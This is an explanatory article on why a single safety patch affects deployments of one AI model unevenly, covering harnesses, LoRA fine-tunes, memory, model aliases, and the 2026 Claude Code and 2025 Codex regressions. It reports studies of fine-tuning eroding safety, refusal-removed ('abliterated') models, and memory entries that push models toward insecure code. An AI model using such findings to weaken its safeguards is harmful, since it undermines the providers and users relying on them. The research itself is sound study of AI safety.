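# Why the Same Safety Update Works Differently Across Deployments of One AI Model

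## What differs between two deployments of the same model?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. A provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains one model, and many businesses build it into their own products. One business gives the model written instructions for answering questions about insurance. Another trains it further on legal contracts, and another lets it edit code and keep notes from one day to the next. A deployment is one running copy of the model together with its instructions, extra training, notes and surrounding software. A fleet is all the deployments that descend from one provider's model and should receive the same updates.

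Providers keep changing their models after release, often for safety reasons. A safety patch is a small change meant to reduce unsafe behavior without retraining the whole model. A patch that works well in one deployment can have little effect in another and cause harm in a third, partly because deployments differ in how much sits between the model and the user.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an online pharmacy runs an assistant on a provider's model, and a customer asks whether it is safe to take two sleeping tablets tonight instead of one.

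The question goes first to the harness, the software around the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a harness by what it controls, including what the model sees, which tools it may call and when it may stop. The harness starts by building the context, which is everything the model reads before it produces its next output. The model itself keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic describes its developer interface as stateless by default, so the customer's software sends the full conversation again with every request. The pharmacy's harness therefore puts together several pieces of text:

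- the system prompt, which holds the pharmacy's standing instructions, such as to refer dosage questions to a pharmacist;
- the conversation so far;
- a stored note, perhaps, that this customer also takes a strong painkiller;
- descriptions of the tools the model can use, such as a prescription lookup.

The customer's question comes last and may be the shortest part.

These layers can conflict. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes how the company read transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code, its coding assistant, and found single requests that told the model both to leave documentation as appropriate and to add no comments.

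A filter may stop the request before the model produces anything. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes real-time classifiers that Anthropic runs for this model to block some high-risk cybersecurity requests. OpenRouter, which sends requests to many companies' models, passes on Anthropic's refusal unchanged.

Whatever passes the filter goes to the weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The model uses them to compute, from the context, a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the sampling settings control how the software picks one. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, while higher temperatures make it more likely to pick less probable ones. Some deployments no longer have this control. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature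 can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from October 2026. Developers adjust an "effort" setting on that model.

The output may be an answer or a call to the prescription lookup. If it is a call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) calls this the orchestration loop, and it repeats until the harness determines that the task is complete. The pharmacy may then run its own filter over the answer. The harness may also save a note, which can appear in the customer's next conversation.

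Two deployments can differ at any of these points, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* notes that two products on the same model can feel completely different because of their harnesses. Safety can differ too. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models under three kinds of system prompt: a neutral one, one that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use. Depending on the prompt, the rate of safe behavior in tool calls ranged from 16% to 73% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 95% for Claude, with each model's weights unchanged. This is good evidence that deployments of one model behave differently, but the experiment did not include an update, so it doesn't show whether one update would affect them differently.

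### Fine-tuning, adapters and memory

Customers fine-tune because general models often fall short on specialized work, such as tasks that need private knowledge (*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, 2026). Fine-tuning continues training on the customer's own examples, which changes the weights the provider supplied.

An adapter is a cheaper way to do it. The customer leaves the base model's weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. The most widely adopted method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For a weight matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then computes with

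W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16 (the width of the thin matrices), B and A together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. The customer can fold BA into W, which yields a single matrix of the original size, as *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) explains. The adapter can also stay separate, so that many customers share one copy of the base model. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system for serving thousands of adapters at once. In both cases, the model's behavior depends on the sum W + BA. If the provider patches W, the sum changes, but the customer trained BA to fit the old W.

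After January 6, 2027, even active OpenAI customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform, according to the company's *Deprecations* page. Existing fine-tunes will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep fine-tuning it.

Memory does not change the model's weights. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes it as the ability to keep, organize and selectively recall information across interactions. In practice, the software stores text and later puts some of it back into the context. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, every Claude Code session begins with an empty context, and the user's instruction files and the model's own notes carry information over from one session to the next. Anthropic also offers a memory tool for developers who build their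 own agents, and the customer keeps its files in storage of their choice.

Two people who ask the same version of ChatGPT the same question on the same day are, in one sense, using two deployments, because the answer can depend on what the system has stored about each of them. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that goes through a user's past chats and composes memories from them. ChatGPT can also draw on saved instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and the system chooses what is relevant. In one of OpenAI's examples, a question about flash equipment for underwater photography gets a generic shopping list without memory, while the answer with memory names parts that fit the user's camera.

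Even the way a sentence enters the context affects how much it changes the model's output. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Google's Gemini text expressing a preference for insecure code. The text raised the rate of vulnerable code by 11.0 to 15.3 percentage points when stored as long-term memory and by 7.0 to 8.3 points when included in the user's prompt.

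### Where an update can act

An intervention, meaning any deliberate change to behavior, can enter a deployment at five places. Its effect then passes through parts that differ between deployments.

| Where the change acts | Example | What its effect passes through |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider trains the model to refuse dangerous requests more reliably | The customer's fine-tune or adapter, then the whole context and the harness |
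| Instructions | The provider or the customer adds a rule to the system prompt | The weights, which determine how closely the model follows the rule, and any instructions or memories that conflict with it |
| Memory | An operator corrects or deletes a stored note | The retrieval step, which may or may not bring up that note, and other notes with the same content |
| Harness | An engineer adds an approval step before a tool runs | The tools this deployment has, and the model's habits in using them |
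| Outside filter | The provider blocks a category of requests | The kind of requests this deployment gets, and what its harness does after a refusal |

The effect of instructions depends on the model's weights. Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models and measured no loss on its coding evaluations. Its older models had needed some of those rules and often wrote incorrect code comments without them. Harnesses are also tied to the weights, because developers now train leading models with particular harnesses, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* points out. For this reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a test of an agent as a test of the harness and the model together.

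### What counts as an effect

Let pᵢ be the rate of unsafe outputs in deployment i, that is, the share of unsafe outputs it would give over a very large number of runs on some fixed set of requests. The effect of an update on that deployment is

effectᵢ = pᵢ(after) − pᵢ(before)

A negative number is an improvement. The requests and the grading have to stay the same on both sides of the comparison, including the answer format and the scoring method. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same benchmark questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, each scored differently. Changing only the format and scoring moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks.

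The definition compares each deployment with its own behavior before the update. For example, two deployments could start at 20% and 5% and both improve by three percentage points. They would still behave differently, but the update would have had the same effect on both. An update is uneven only if its effects differ between deployments.

Suppose a tester sends 100 requests to each of three deployments before and after a patch. Unsafe outputs fall from 10 to 2 in deployment A, stay at 1 in B, and rise from 10 to 12 in C, so the measured effects are −8, 0 and +2 percentage points. The patch appears to have helped A, but it may have had some effect on B and may not have harmed C.

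B's rate of unsafe outputs was only 1% before the patch, so it could fall by at most one percentage point. The patch removed four-fifths of A's unsafe outputs. The same proportional cut would take B from 1% to 0.2%, and nearly one in five batches of 100 requests would still contain an unsafe output. B's lack of measured improvement is therefore compatible with the patch working just as well there as in A.

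The choice of scale also matters because deployments can start from different rates. In one of Gringras's comparisons, a second copy of the model criticized the first one's answers to questions about social bias. The rate of the cautious answer, "unknown", rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. This is an increase of only 1.8 points, but the odds of a cautious answer (its rate divided by the rate of all other answers) rose by a factor of 2.40. Two deployments with unequal effects in points can have equal effects in odds, and the reverse.

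C's problem is chance, because models draw their outputs at random. Even an unpatched deployment will give different counts on different days. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four small open-weight models on 876 harmful prompts, under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the model refused in some runs and complied, wholly or partly, in others. At temperature zero, the verdict still varied for 5% to 12% of the prompts, which Larsen attributes to small differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to noise in the grading. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that coding agents' scores also varied over ten runs of an identical setup, even at temperature zero.

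Even if C's true rate of unsafe outputs stayed at 10%, there would be a more than one-in-three chance of the second batch containing at least two more of them than the first. The usual 95% interval for C's change runs from about −7 to +11 points, so the patch may have harmed C, had no effect, or helped it almost as much as it helped A. Detecting a true rise from 10% to 12% with reasonable confidence would take nearly 4,000 independent requests in each batch. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) warns that repeats of the same prompt do not count as independent.

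A and C both began at 10%, so their starting points cannot explain the gap between them. If a larger test confirmed the gap, something in C would have to be changing what the patch does. C's fine-tune might have overwritten the behavior that the patch relies on, or its system prompt might counteract the patch. Either would be a real interaction between the update and the deployment, and C would need a different fix.

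A hundred requests are also too few to establish an interaction, meaning that the patch's effect differs between A and C. The improvement in A is distinguishable from chance, with an interval from about −14 to −2 points. But A's effect minus C's is −10 points, with an interval from about −21 to +1, which includes zero. A tester who reports that the patch "worked in A and failed in C" has a clear result for A and an unclear one for C, and has not yet shown that the two effects differ.

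Some interactions between an update and a deployment can be seen without statistics. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it enforced a check on every account. A request fails if the customer's code edits the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message, and then sends back a piece of the model's reasoning from a later turn. Customers whose harness makes such edits get errors, while the rest can switch models without noticing the check.

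The evidence on safety behavior is harder to interpret. Gringras tested a harness that splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate model call and merges the answers. On questions that test for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever opinion the user has voiced, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse with the harness than when it answered directly, while Meta's Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. A floor or ceiling can shrink an effect but not reverse it, so this looks like a real interaction between model and harness. Some of it may be a measurement artifact, since the splitting removed the multiple-choice options from most of the separate calls. Opus and Llama are also different models, so it would take experiments on fine-tunes to show whether two fine-tunes of one model can differ as much in their response to the same safety patch.

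## Does every deployment receive the same update?

The comparison of deployments A and C assumed that both had received the patch. In a real fleet, some deployments get an update weeks after others, and some never get it. The provider chooses the release date, but cloud platforms, customers and individual users also influence when a deployment adopts the update. A deployment that never received a patch can produce the same outputs as one in which the patch failed, but the two need different fixes.

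### Pinned versions and moving aliases

A customer's software specifies a model by name in every request. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that each of the company's model names refers to one fixed version. Anthropic does not change the weights behind an existing name, and it releases updated models under new names. Names without a date, such as "claude-sonnet-4-6", are also fixed, though they may look like pointers to the latest release. If Anthropic trains its next model to refuse dangerous requests more reliably, a customer gets the improvement only after someone changes the model name in the code.

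Other parts of the service, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling software, can still change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic calls such a change the most likely cause when a stable model starts to behave differently. A safety patch to a classifier can therefore reach customers who have not changed their code, while a patch to the weights reaches each customer only when they switch to the updated model.

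For models older than the 4.6 generation, Anthropic's API also accepts short aliases that point to the newest dated version. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic said that it typically moved aliases to a new version within a week of its release, and it recommended dated names for production. After such a move, two customers might have thought they were on the same model when the one using the alias had automatically received new weights and the one using the dated name still had the old ones.

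Claude Code has aliases of its own, and their meaning depends on where the customer buys access. Anthropic's *Model configuration* gives these:

| Alias | Anthropic's API | Claude Platform on AWS | Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `opus` | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.6 |
| `sonnet` | Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
| `haiku` | Haiku 5.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |

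If a company tells all its developers to use "sonnet", they could be using three different models. According to its *Model deprecations*, Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5 from its own API on November 30, 2026, but Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Bedrock.

The model a developer gets also depends on which version of Claude Code is installed on their machine. Older versions resolve the aliases to older models, and Sonnet 5.5 needs version 2.1.284 or later. Claude Code follows the newest release by default, but Anthropic also offers a "stable" channel, which is typically about a week behind and skips releases with major regressions. Users who installed Claude Code through the Linux package managers apt, dnf or apk have to upgrade it by hand. In a staged rollout, the provider creates such differences on purpose by releasing the update to a growing share of deployments and checking the results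 between stages.

A filter that reaches every deployment can still affect them differently. Opus 5.5 runs with classifiers that mostly flag cybersecurity and biology content. When they flag a cybersecurity request, Claude Code normally re-runs it on the older Opus 4.8, and the session then stays on that model. Anthropic explains that on Bedrock, Google's platform and Foundry, this works only if Claude Code can identify both models from the customer's setup. Otherwise, the request ends in a refusal.

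Suppose Anthropic made the classifier stricter and it began to flag more harmless security work. One customer would get more answers from an older model, while another would get more refusals. A test for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) would show a regression only in the second customer's deployment, although both deployments received the same change.

### Retirement dates and stranded fine-tunes

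Customers who keep the same model name in their requests eventually have to change it, because providers retire old models and requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. On November 23, 2026, for example, it announced that it would retire Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, 60 days later. Until the retirement date, a customer can keep using an old model without getting the improvements made to newer ones. The last version of Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025, and a customer could run it on Anthropic's API for 14 months.

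OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months' notice for specialized variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require a shorter period. GPT-4.1 is due to shut down on January 14, 2027, three months after the notice on October 14, 2026.

Customers who leave the same old model can also end up on different new ones. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of the automation platform that workflows with Claude Sonnet 4 would fail after that date, and recommended Sonnet 4.6 instead. Anthropic now recommends Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement for Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4.6 is still active, so customers who followed Make's advice in June do not yet have a deadline to move again.

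A customer with a fine-tuned model can't update it just by changing the model name, because a new base would need new training. Fine-tunes of GPT-4.1 still run on weights from April 2025, without the safety training that OpenAI gave its later models. They will stop working together with their base on January 14, 2027, eight days after OpenAI closes its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new jobs. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but the old fine-tuning won't carry over. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer asked whether the money and compute spent on a GPT-4.1 mini fine-tune would go to waste.

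A developer can't retire open-weight models that people have already downloaded. It can publish a patched version, but each owner decides whether to install it, and the old files keep working, as do any fine-tunes made from them. The developer's filters don't cover these copies because the requests never pass through its servers.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026, many users of Claude Code complained that it had gotten worse. Fortune (2026) reported that several had canceled their subscriptions and a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the software around the model. These changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API.

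On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort level, which controls how much the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 had sometimes reasoned for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on the default. The company reversed the change on April 7.

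The second change, on March 26, concerned sessions that a user had left idle. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so at each turn the model can draw on its reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic caches the input to make closely spaced calls cheaper, and drops it after a period of inactivity. When the user comes back, the service has to process the whole history again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites an extreme case from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user with 900,000 tokens of context who returned after an hour could use up a significant part of their usage allowance on the next message. Anthropic therefore decided to clear the old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour.

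Because of a bug, once a session had been idle for an hour, the program cleared the old reasoning on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. A user message sent while Claude was using a tool counted as a new turn, so even the reasoning behind the current work disappeared. Claude continued without its reasons for what it had already done, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The shortened histories also no longer matched the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than they expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

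The third change came on April 16 with Opus 4.7. That model tends to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

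To see why this looked like one inconsistent decline, imagine two people who use Opus 4.6 and install every release immediately. The first keeps the default effort level and never pauses for an hour. The second has chosen high effort and often resumes a session after an hour's lunch break.

| Dates in 2026 | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Lower effort | No change |
| March 26–April 6 | Lower effort | Lost reasoning after a break |
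| April 7–9 | Back to normal | Lost reasoning after a break |
| April 10–15 | Normal | Back to normal |
| April 16–20 | Length limits | Length limits |

On April 8, the first user would have said the problem was over, while the second would have said nothing had improved. A third user who switched to Opus 4.7 on April 16 would have received a new model and a new instruction on the same day, and could hardly have told their effects apart. Anthropic found the initial reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

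Outside analysts also had difficulty separating the causes. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 session files and found that Claude had come to reason less and to start editing before it had done its research. These symptoms fit Anthropic's account, but the lower effort level and the caching bug could each have contributed to them.

The caching bug was hard to notice because it appeared only in stale sessions and not all Anthropic staff used the public version of Claude Code. Two unrelated experiments made it even harder to notice. One ran only on the company's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The faulty code had already passed human and automated review and several kinds of tests, and engineers needed more than a week to find and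 confirm the cause. The evaluations before release were too narrow to catch the problem with the length limits. Tests of the effort level change had shown some loss, but Anthropic had judged the shorter waits worth it.

Users on the same release all had the caching bug, but it harmed only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The lower default effort level is closer to unequal delivery, because users who had chosen their own level did not get it. The length limits reached Sonnet 4.6 and both Opus models. The reported drop was the same for the two Opus models, so the published result gives no sign of an uneven effect, but it is a single figure, without an error range, from an evaluation that Anthropic does not name. Anthropic wrote the limits with Opus 4.7 in mind, and has since added guidance to its CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that Claude Code reads, to restrict model-specific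 changes to the intended model.

The repairs also had to reach each user's copy of the program. Version 2.1.101 of Claude Code fixed the caching bug, and version 2.1.116 removed the length limits. InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who still found the limits in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user may have had an outdated copy of the program, or the repair may have been incomplete.

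### Hardware, sampling and a security change

Six months earlier, OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, and found different causes. The complaints had grown around the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex on September 15, 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found several small faults and no single large one.

The team ran evaluations on each type of machine that served the model and found slightly worse performance on some of the older ones, which it then took out of service. Two users with the same model, instructions and harness could have received answers of different quality because their requests went to different machines. This difference between deployments could easily be mistaken for an uneven effect of an update. If a tester ran the "before" requests on new machines and the "after" requests on old ones, a harmless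 update would seem to have caused a regression.

Another bug was in the sampling software, which restricts the tokens the model can choose so that its output fits a required format. The bug produced sequences unlike those the model had learned from, and some answers changed language mid-sentence. In Tibo's example, an English explanation of some code turns into Korean. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, so a test of 100 random sessions would miss it more than three times out of four.

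The team also reduced the number of setups in use. It removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a change on or off without a new release, and was working on removing 80 more. All OpenAI employees moved to the same setup as outside users.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) records a bug that degraded a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 between August 5 and September 4, 2025, and a second bug that affected some requests to Sonnet 4, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3. Anthropic told developers in its documentation that year that models with the same date in their name were identical on all platforms and did not change. Customers who had pinned Sonnet 4 could still get worse answers on some requests but not others.

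The Codex investigation missed at least one fault, which came from a security measure. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traces the fault to a change OpenAI made on September 30, 2025, to harden Codex against attack. OpenAI released the change the next day in version 0.43.0. Codex starts other programs to do parts of its work, and these normally inherit settings called environment variables from the user's system. After the change, some of these variables differed from those in the user's command line. The programs then fell back to other behavior without a clear error message, and users might notice only that Codex felt slow.

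The problem appeared only in release builds with certain arrangements of these variables. OpenAI's investigators had evaluated every version from 0.40 onward, including the affected ones, without finding it. Fitch, an outside developer, reported the cause with a reproduction and benchmarks on January 8, 2026, and a fix followed the next day. For more than three months, the same security change had disrupted the agent's tools on some users' machines but not on others.

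## How does a customer's fine-tune change what a safety patch does?

Customers fine-tune their copies of a model, so a patch that reaches every deployment on the same day still acts on different weights in each one. Fine-tuning is also one of the main reasons that deployments need patches. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that it could weaken a model's safety training even when the customer's examples were harmless. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) cites this work and reports the same effect after fine-tuning five open-weight models on four ordinary tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic. On average, the attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer) rose from 32% to 40%.

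After a patch, a fine-tuned deployment has the weights

θ = θ₀ + u + s

where θ₀ stands for the base model's weights, u for the customer's change and s for the safety patch. A provider that tests the patch on its own model measures the difference in behavior between θ₀ and θ₀ + s. The customer gets the difference between θ₀ + u and θ₀ + u + s, which can be much larger or smaller, or go the other way.

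### Why adding weights does not add behaviors

Take a toy model with only two weights, a and b. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and both weights start at 1. The patch adds 1 to a. With an input of 1, the patch's effect depends on what the customer has done to b:

| Customer's b | Output before the patch | Output after the patch | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 1 | 2 | +1 |
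| 3 | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Language models have dozens of layers. A change to an early layer reaches the output only through the later ones, which the customer may have altered.

The same point holds for any measurement f of a model's output. For small changes to the weights, *A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging* (2026) uses a first-order approximation, which for two changes gives

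f(θ₀ + u + s) ≈ f(θ₀) + J·u + J·s

J measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. If this linear approximation were exact, the patch would contribute J·s in every deployment. The first term that involves both changes is uᵀHs, where H measures how the effect of changing one weight depends on the value of another. In the toy model, this term is the customer's change to b times the patch's change to a, and it accounts for all the differences in the table. It grows with the size of the customer's change, so heavy fine-tuning can move a patch's effect further from what was intended.

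According to *Model Merging* (2026), several weight changes can be added without interfering if each affects the output only on inputs from its own task. A legal fine-tune would then change only answers about contracts, and a safety patch only answers to dangerous requests. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't separate the changes this cleanly, so they interfere when added. Safety patches often fail to meet the condition because ordinary fine-tunes have already changed the answers to dangerous requests, as the rise in attack success in Wang's experiments shows.

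Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured how far real models depart from simple addition. They trained separate adapters for code, math and safety on the same base model and added them in pairs. They then compared the merged model's next-token probabilities with those expected if the two effects added up. Their interference score is this gap divided by the merged model's total change from the base model.

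On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the code and safety pair scored 6.0 points higher than the code and math pair on code prompts. The difference was 7.6 points on general instructions and only 0.1 on math problems. Larger models gave similar results on code and general instructions. A customer's fine-tune can therefore interfere with a safety change on some kinds of requests and barely affect it on others.

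The format of the prompts also mattered. On one set of public code prompts, the difference fell from 6.9 points to 0.3 when Zhu and colleagues put the prompts into the template they had used to train the adapters. In a different chat template, it was 12.5 points. In a companion study, Zhu traces the drop to the denominator of the score, not to a change in the interference. A customer who tests a patched model only in its training format could miss the problem. However, the score is based on probabilities, and we can't tell from a high score whether the model gives more unsafe answers.

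Small differences in how well a patch works can have large effects on behavior. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) varied the strength of a safety correction on a fine-tuned Llama 2 model. The attack success rate stayed relatively high at low strengths, then dropped sharply above 0.8 and settled near zero. If two fine-tunes need slightly different amounts of correction, the same strength could be enough for one and nearly useless for the other.

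Interference can also damage what the customer's fine-tune learned. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) merged two fine-tunes of Google's Gemma 3 1B, one trained to classify prompts as harmful or harmless and one trained to refuse harmful prompts. It describes the result as refusal overwriting the recognition of harmful prompts. A company that uses its fine-tune to moderate a forum relies on those classifications, so a patch that strengthens refusal could break its product.

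### One layer, worked through

As a model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations for harmful requests, subtract the average for harmless ones, and get a direction associated with declining to answer. This is the refusal direction. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, built a patch that strengthens it. For a layer with weight matrix W, the patch is

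ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

Here v is a vector of length 1 along the base model's refusal direction, and λ sets the patch's strength. The patch adds λ(v·y)v to the layer's original output y. With λ = 0.2, the part of y along v grows by 20%, and the part at right angles to v stays the same.

Fine-tuning can rotate the refusal direction. Let r be the fine-tune's refusal direction, also of length 1, and let c be the cosine of the angle between r and v, which is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. A refusal signal of 10 units along r has 10c units along v. The patch adds λ × 10c units in the direction of v, and a fraction c of this lies along r. The signal therefore grows by 10λc² units, a boost of λc².

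| Cosine c | Signal along v | Patch adds (λ = 0.2) | Of which along r | Boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.18 | 1.8 | 0.36 | 0.065 | 0.65% |

At a cosine of 0.5, most of what the patch adds is perpendicular to the direction it should strengthen. That part may do nothing, or it may change something unrelated to refusal.

This calculation assumes that the patch works from the fine-tuned layer's output, but Han and Takahashi compute ΔW once for each base model and add it to every fine-tune. If the base weights still produce the full 10 units along v, the boost is λc instead, or 3.6% at a cosine of 0.18. Either way, the patch should do less for a fine-tune whose refusal direction has turned further away.

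### The prediction against public fine-tunes

Han and Takahashi tested their patch on models that other people had fine-tuned and published on Hugging Face. The main test covered eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four of Qwen3-1.7B. These included coding assistants, models for calling tools and models trained to refuse less. One of the eight Llama models was the version before Meta's instruction training, so it is not really a fine-tune of the patched base.

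The researchers made one patch for each base, with a separate v for each block of layers. They used about 60% of the prompts from 15 benchmarks to find the directions and tested on the rest. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on safety, resistance to cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning, then averaged the four scores to get an overall score.

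On the Llama models, the mean safety score rose by 8.5 points, from 50.9 to 59.3 after rounding, which is higher than the unmodified base model's 55.8. The mean overall score rose by only 2.3 points. The results for individual models varied much more:

| Model | Cosine | Predicted boost (λc²) | Overall score relative to base, before patch | Change with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama** | | | | |
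| Aegis-SFT-DPO | 0.18 | 0.65% | −14.3 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (before instruction training) | 0.40 | 3.2% | −15.5 | +6.1 |
| code-instruct | 0.41 | 3.4% | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| CyberXP | 0.86 | 14.8% | +3.7 | −1.1 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | 0.88 | 15.5% | −3.8 | +5.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | 0.98 | 19.2% | +3.0 | −1.8 |
| APIGen-FC | 0.98 | 19.2% | −3.9 | +4.1 |
| Abliterated | 1.00 | 20% | −1.3 | +1.1 |
| **Qwen** | | | | |
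| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | 0.71 | 10.1% | −0.9 | +5.2 |
| DynaGuard | 0.92 | 16.9% | −10.1 | +5.7 |
| Sushi-Coder | 0.97 | 18.8% | −13.8 | +0.1 |
| hh_harmful | 0.98 | 19.2% | −6.1 | +0.2 |

The results do not match the one-layer account's prediction that models with a higher cosine gain more. Aegis had the lowest cosine and gained the most, while Sushi-Coder had a cosine near 1 and gained almost nothing. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between cosine and gain was about −0.40, although 12 models are too few to distinguish this from zero.

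One reason may be that a single cosine describes a model poorly. Han and Takahashi measured it at one middle layer, but the patch acts on every block. For several models, choosing a different layer or different token positions shifted the cosine by about 0.5. In a later test with larger models, one fine-tune had a cosine of 1.00 at layer 28 because its adapter had changed only layers 48 to 63. Zhu and colleagues cite a similar finding by Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) that simple angles between adapters' weights did not reliably predict interference.

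The overall score is also an imperfect test of a prediction about refusal, because it averages safety with willingness to answer harmless requests. For hh_harmful, the patch raised safety by 4.6 points and lowered willingness by 4.2, so the average barely changed even though refusal changed considerably. Averaging doesn't explain why the prediction failed for Vikhr, whose safety score rose by only 0.5 points despite a cosine of 0.98.

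The number of points a fine-tune had lost relative to the base model better predicts the patch's effect, at least for the Llama models. The three models whose scores fell after the patch had started above the base model or only slightly below it, and the two that had lost the most gained the most. The rank correlation between loss and gain is 0.86. Some of this correlation comes from noise, because an unluckily low score before the patch makes both the loss and the gain look larger. But chance can hardly explain losses of 14 or 15 points. The pattern does not hold for Qwen, where Sushi-Coder had lost 13.8 points and regained almost none of them.

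Wang's team found a clearer case with an adapter that they had trained to restore safe behavior in a deliberately weakened copy of a model. They added it at one fixed strength to four fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Fine-tuning task | Attack success before | Attack success after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 50.6% | 35.3% | −15.4 |
| Sentiment | 56.4% | 36.4% | −20.1 |
| Logical inference | 43.4% | 36.5% | −6.9 |
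| Yes-or-no questions | 47.9% | 35.7% | −12.2 |

The adapter's largest effect was nearly three times its smallest, mostly because the four models had drifted by different amounts. With the adapter, they ended up within about 1.2 points of each other and slightly below the original model's 38.1%. Tuning the adapter's strength separately for each model lowered attack success by only another 1.0 to 1.6 points. With tuned strengths, Wang and colleagues report cuts of 2.8 to 26.0 points across all 20 fine-tunes, but that range combines results from five base models and five different adapters.

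### How solid are these results?

Han and Takahashi's main models are very small. The unmodified Llama scored only 16.9 out of 100 on general knowledge and reasoning, which leaves little room to detect damage. They also tested larger models, with λ at 0.4. Across four fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B, the mean overall score rose by 0.6 points, while willingness to answer harmless requests fell by 4.4 points. Across four fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-27B, the mean overall score fell by 0.4 points and willingness fell by 7.6. Only part of the patch could attach to one of the 27B models, a pruned coding model, because some of its layers had a different shape.

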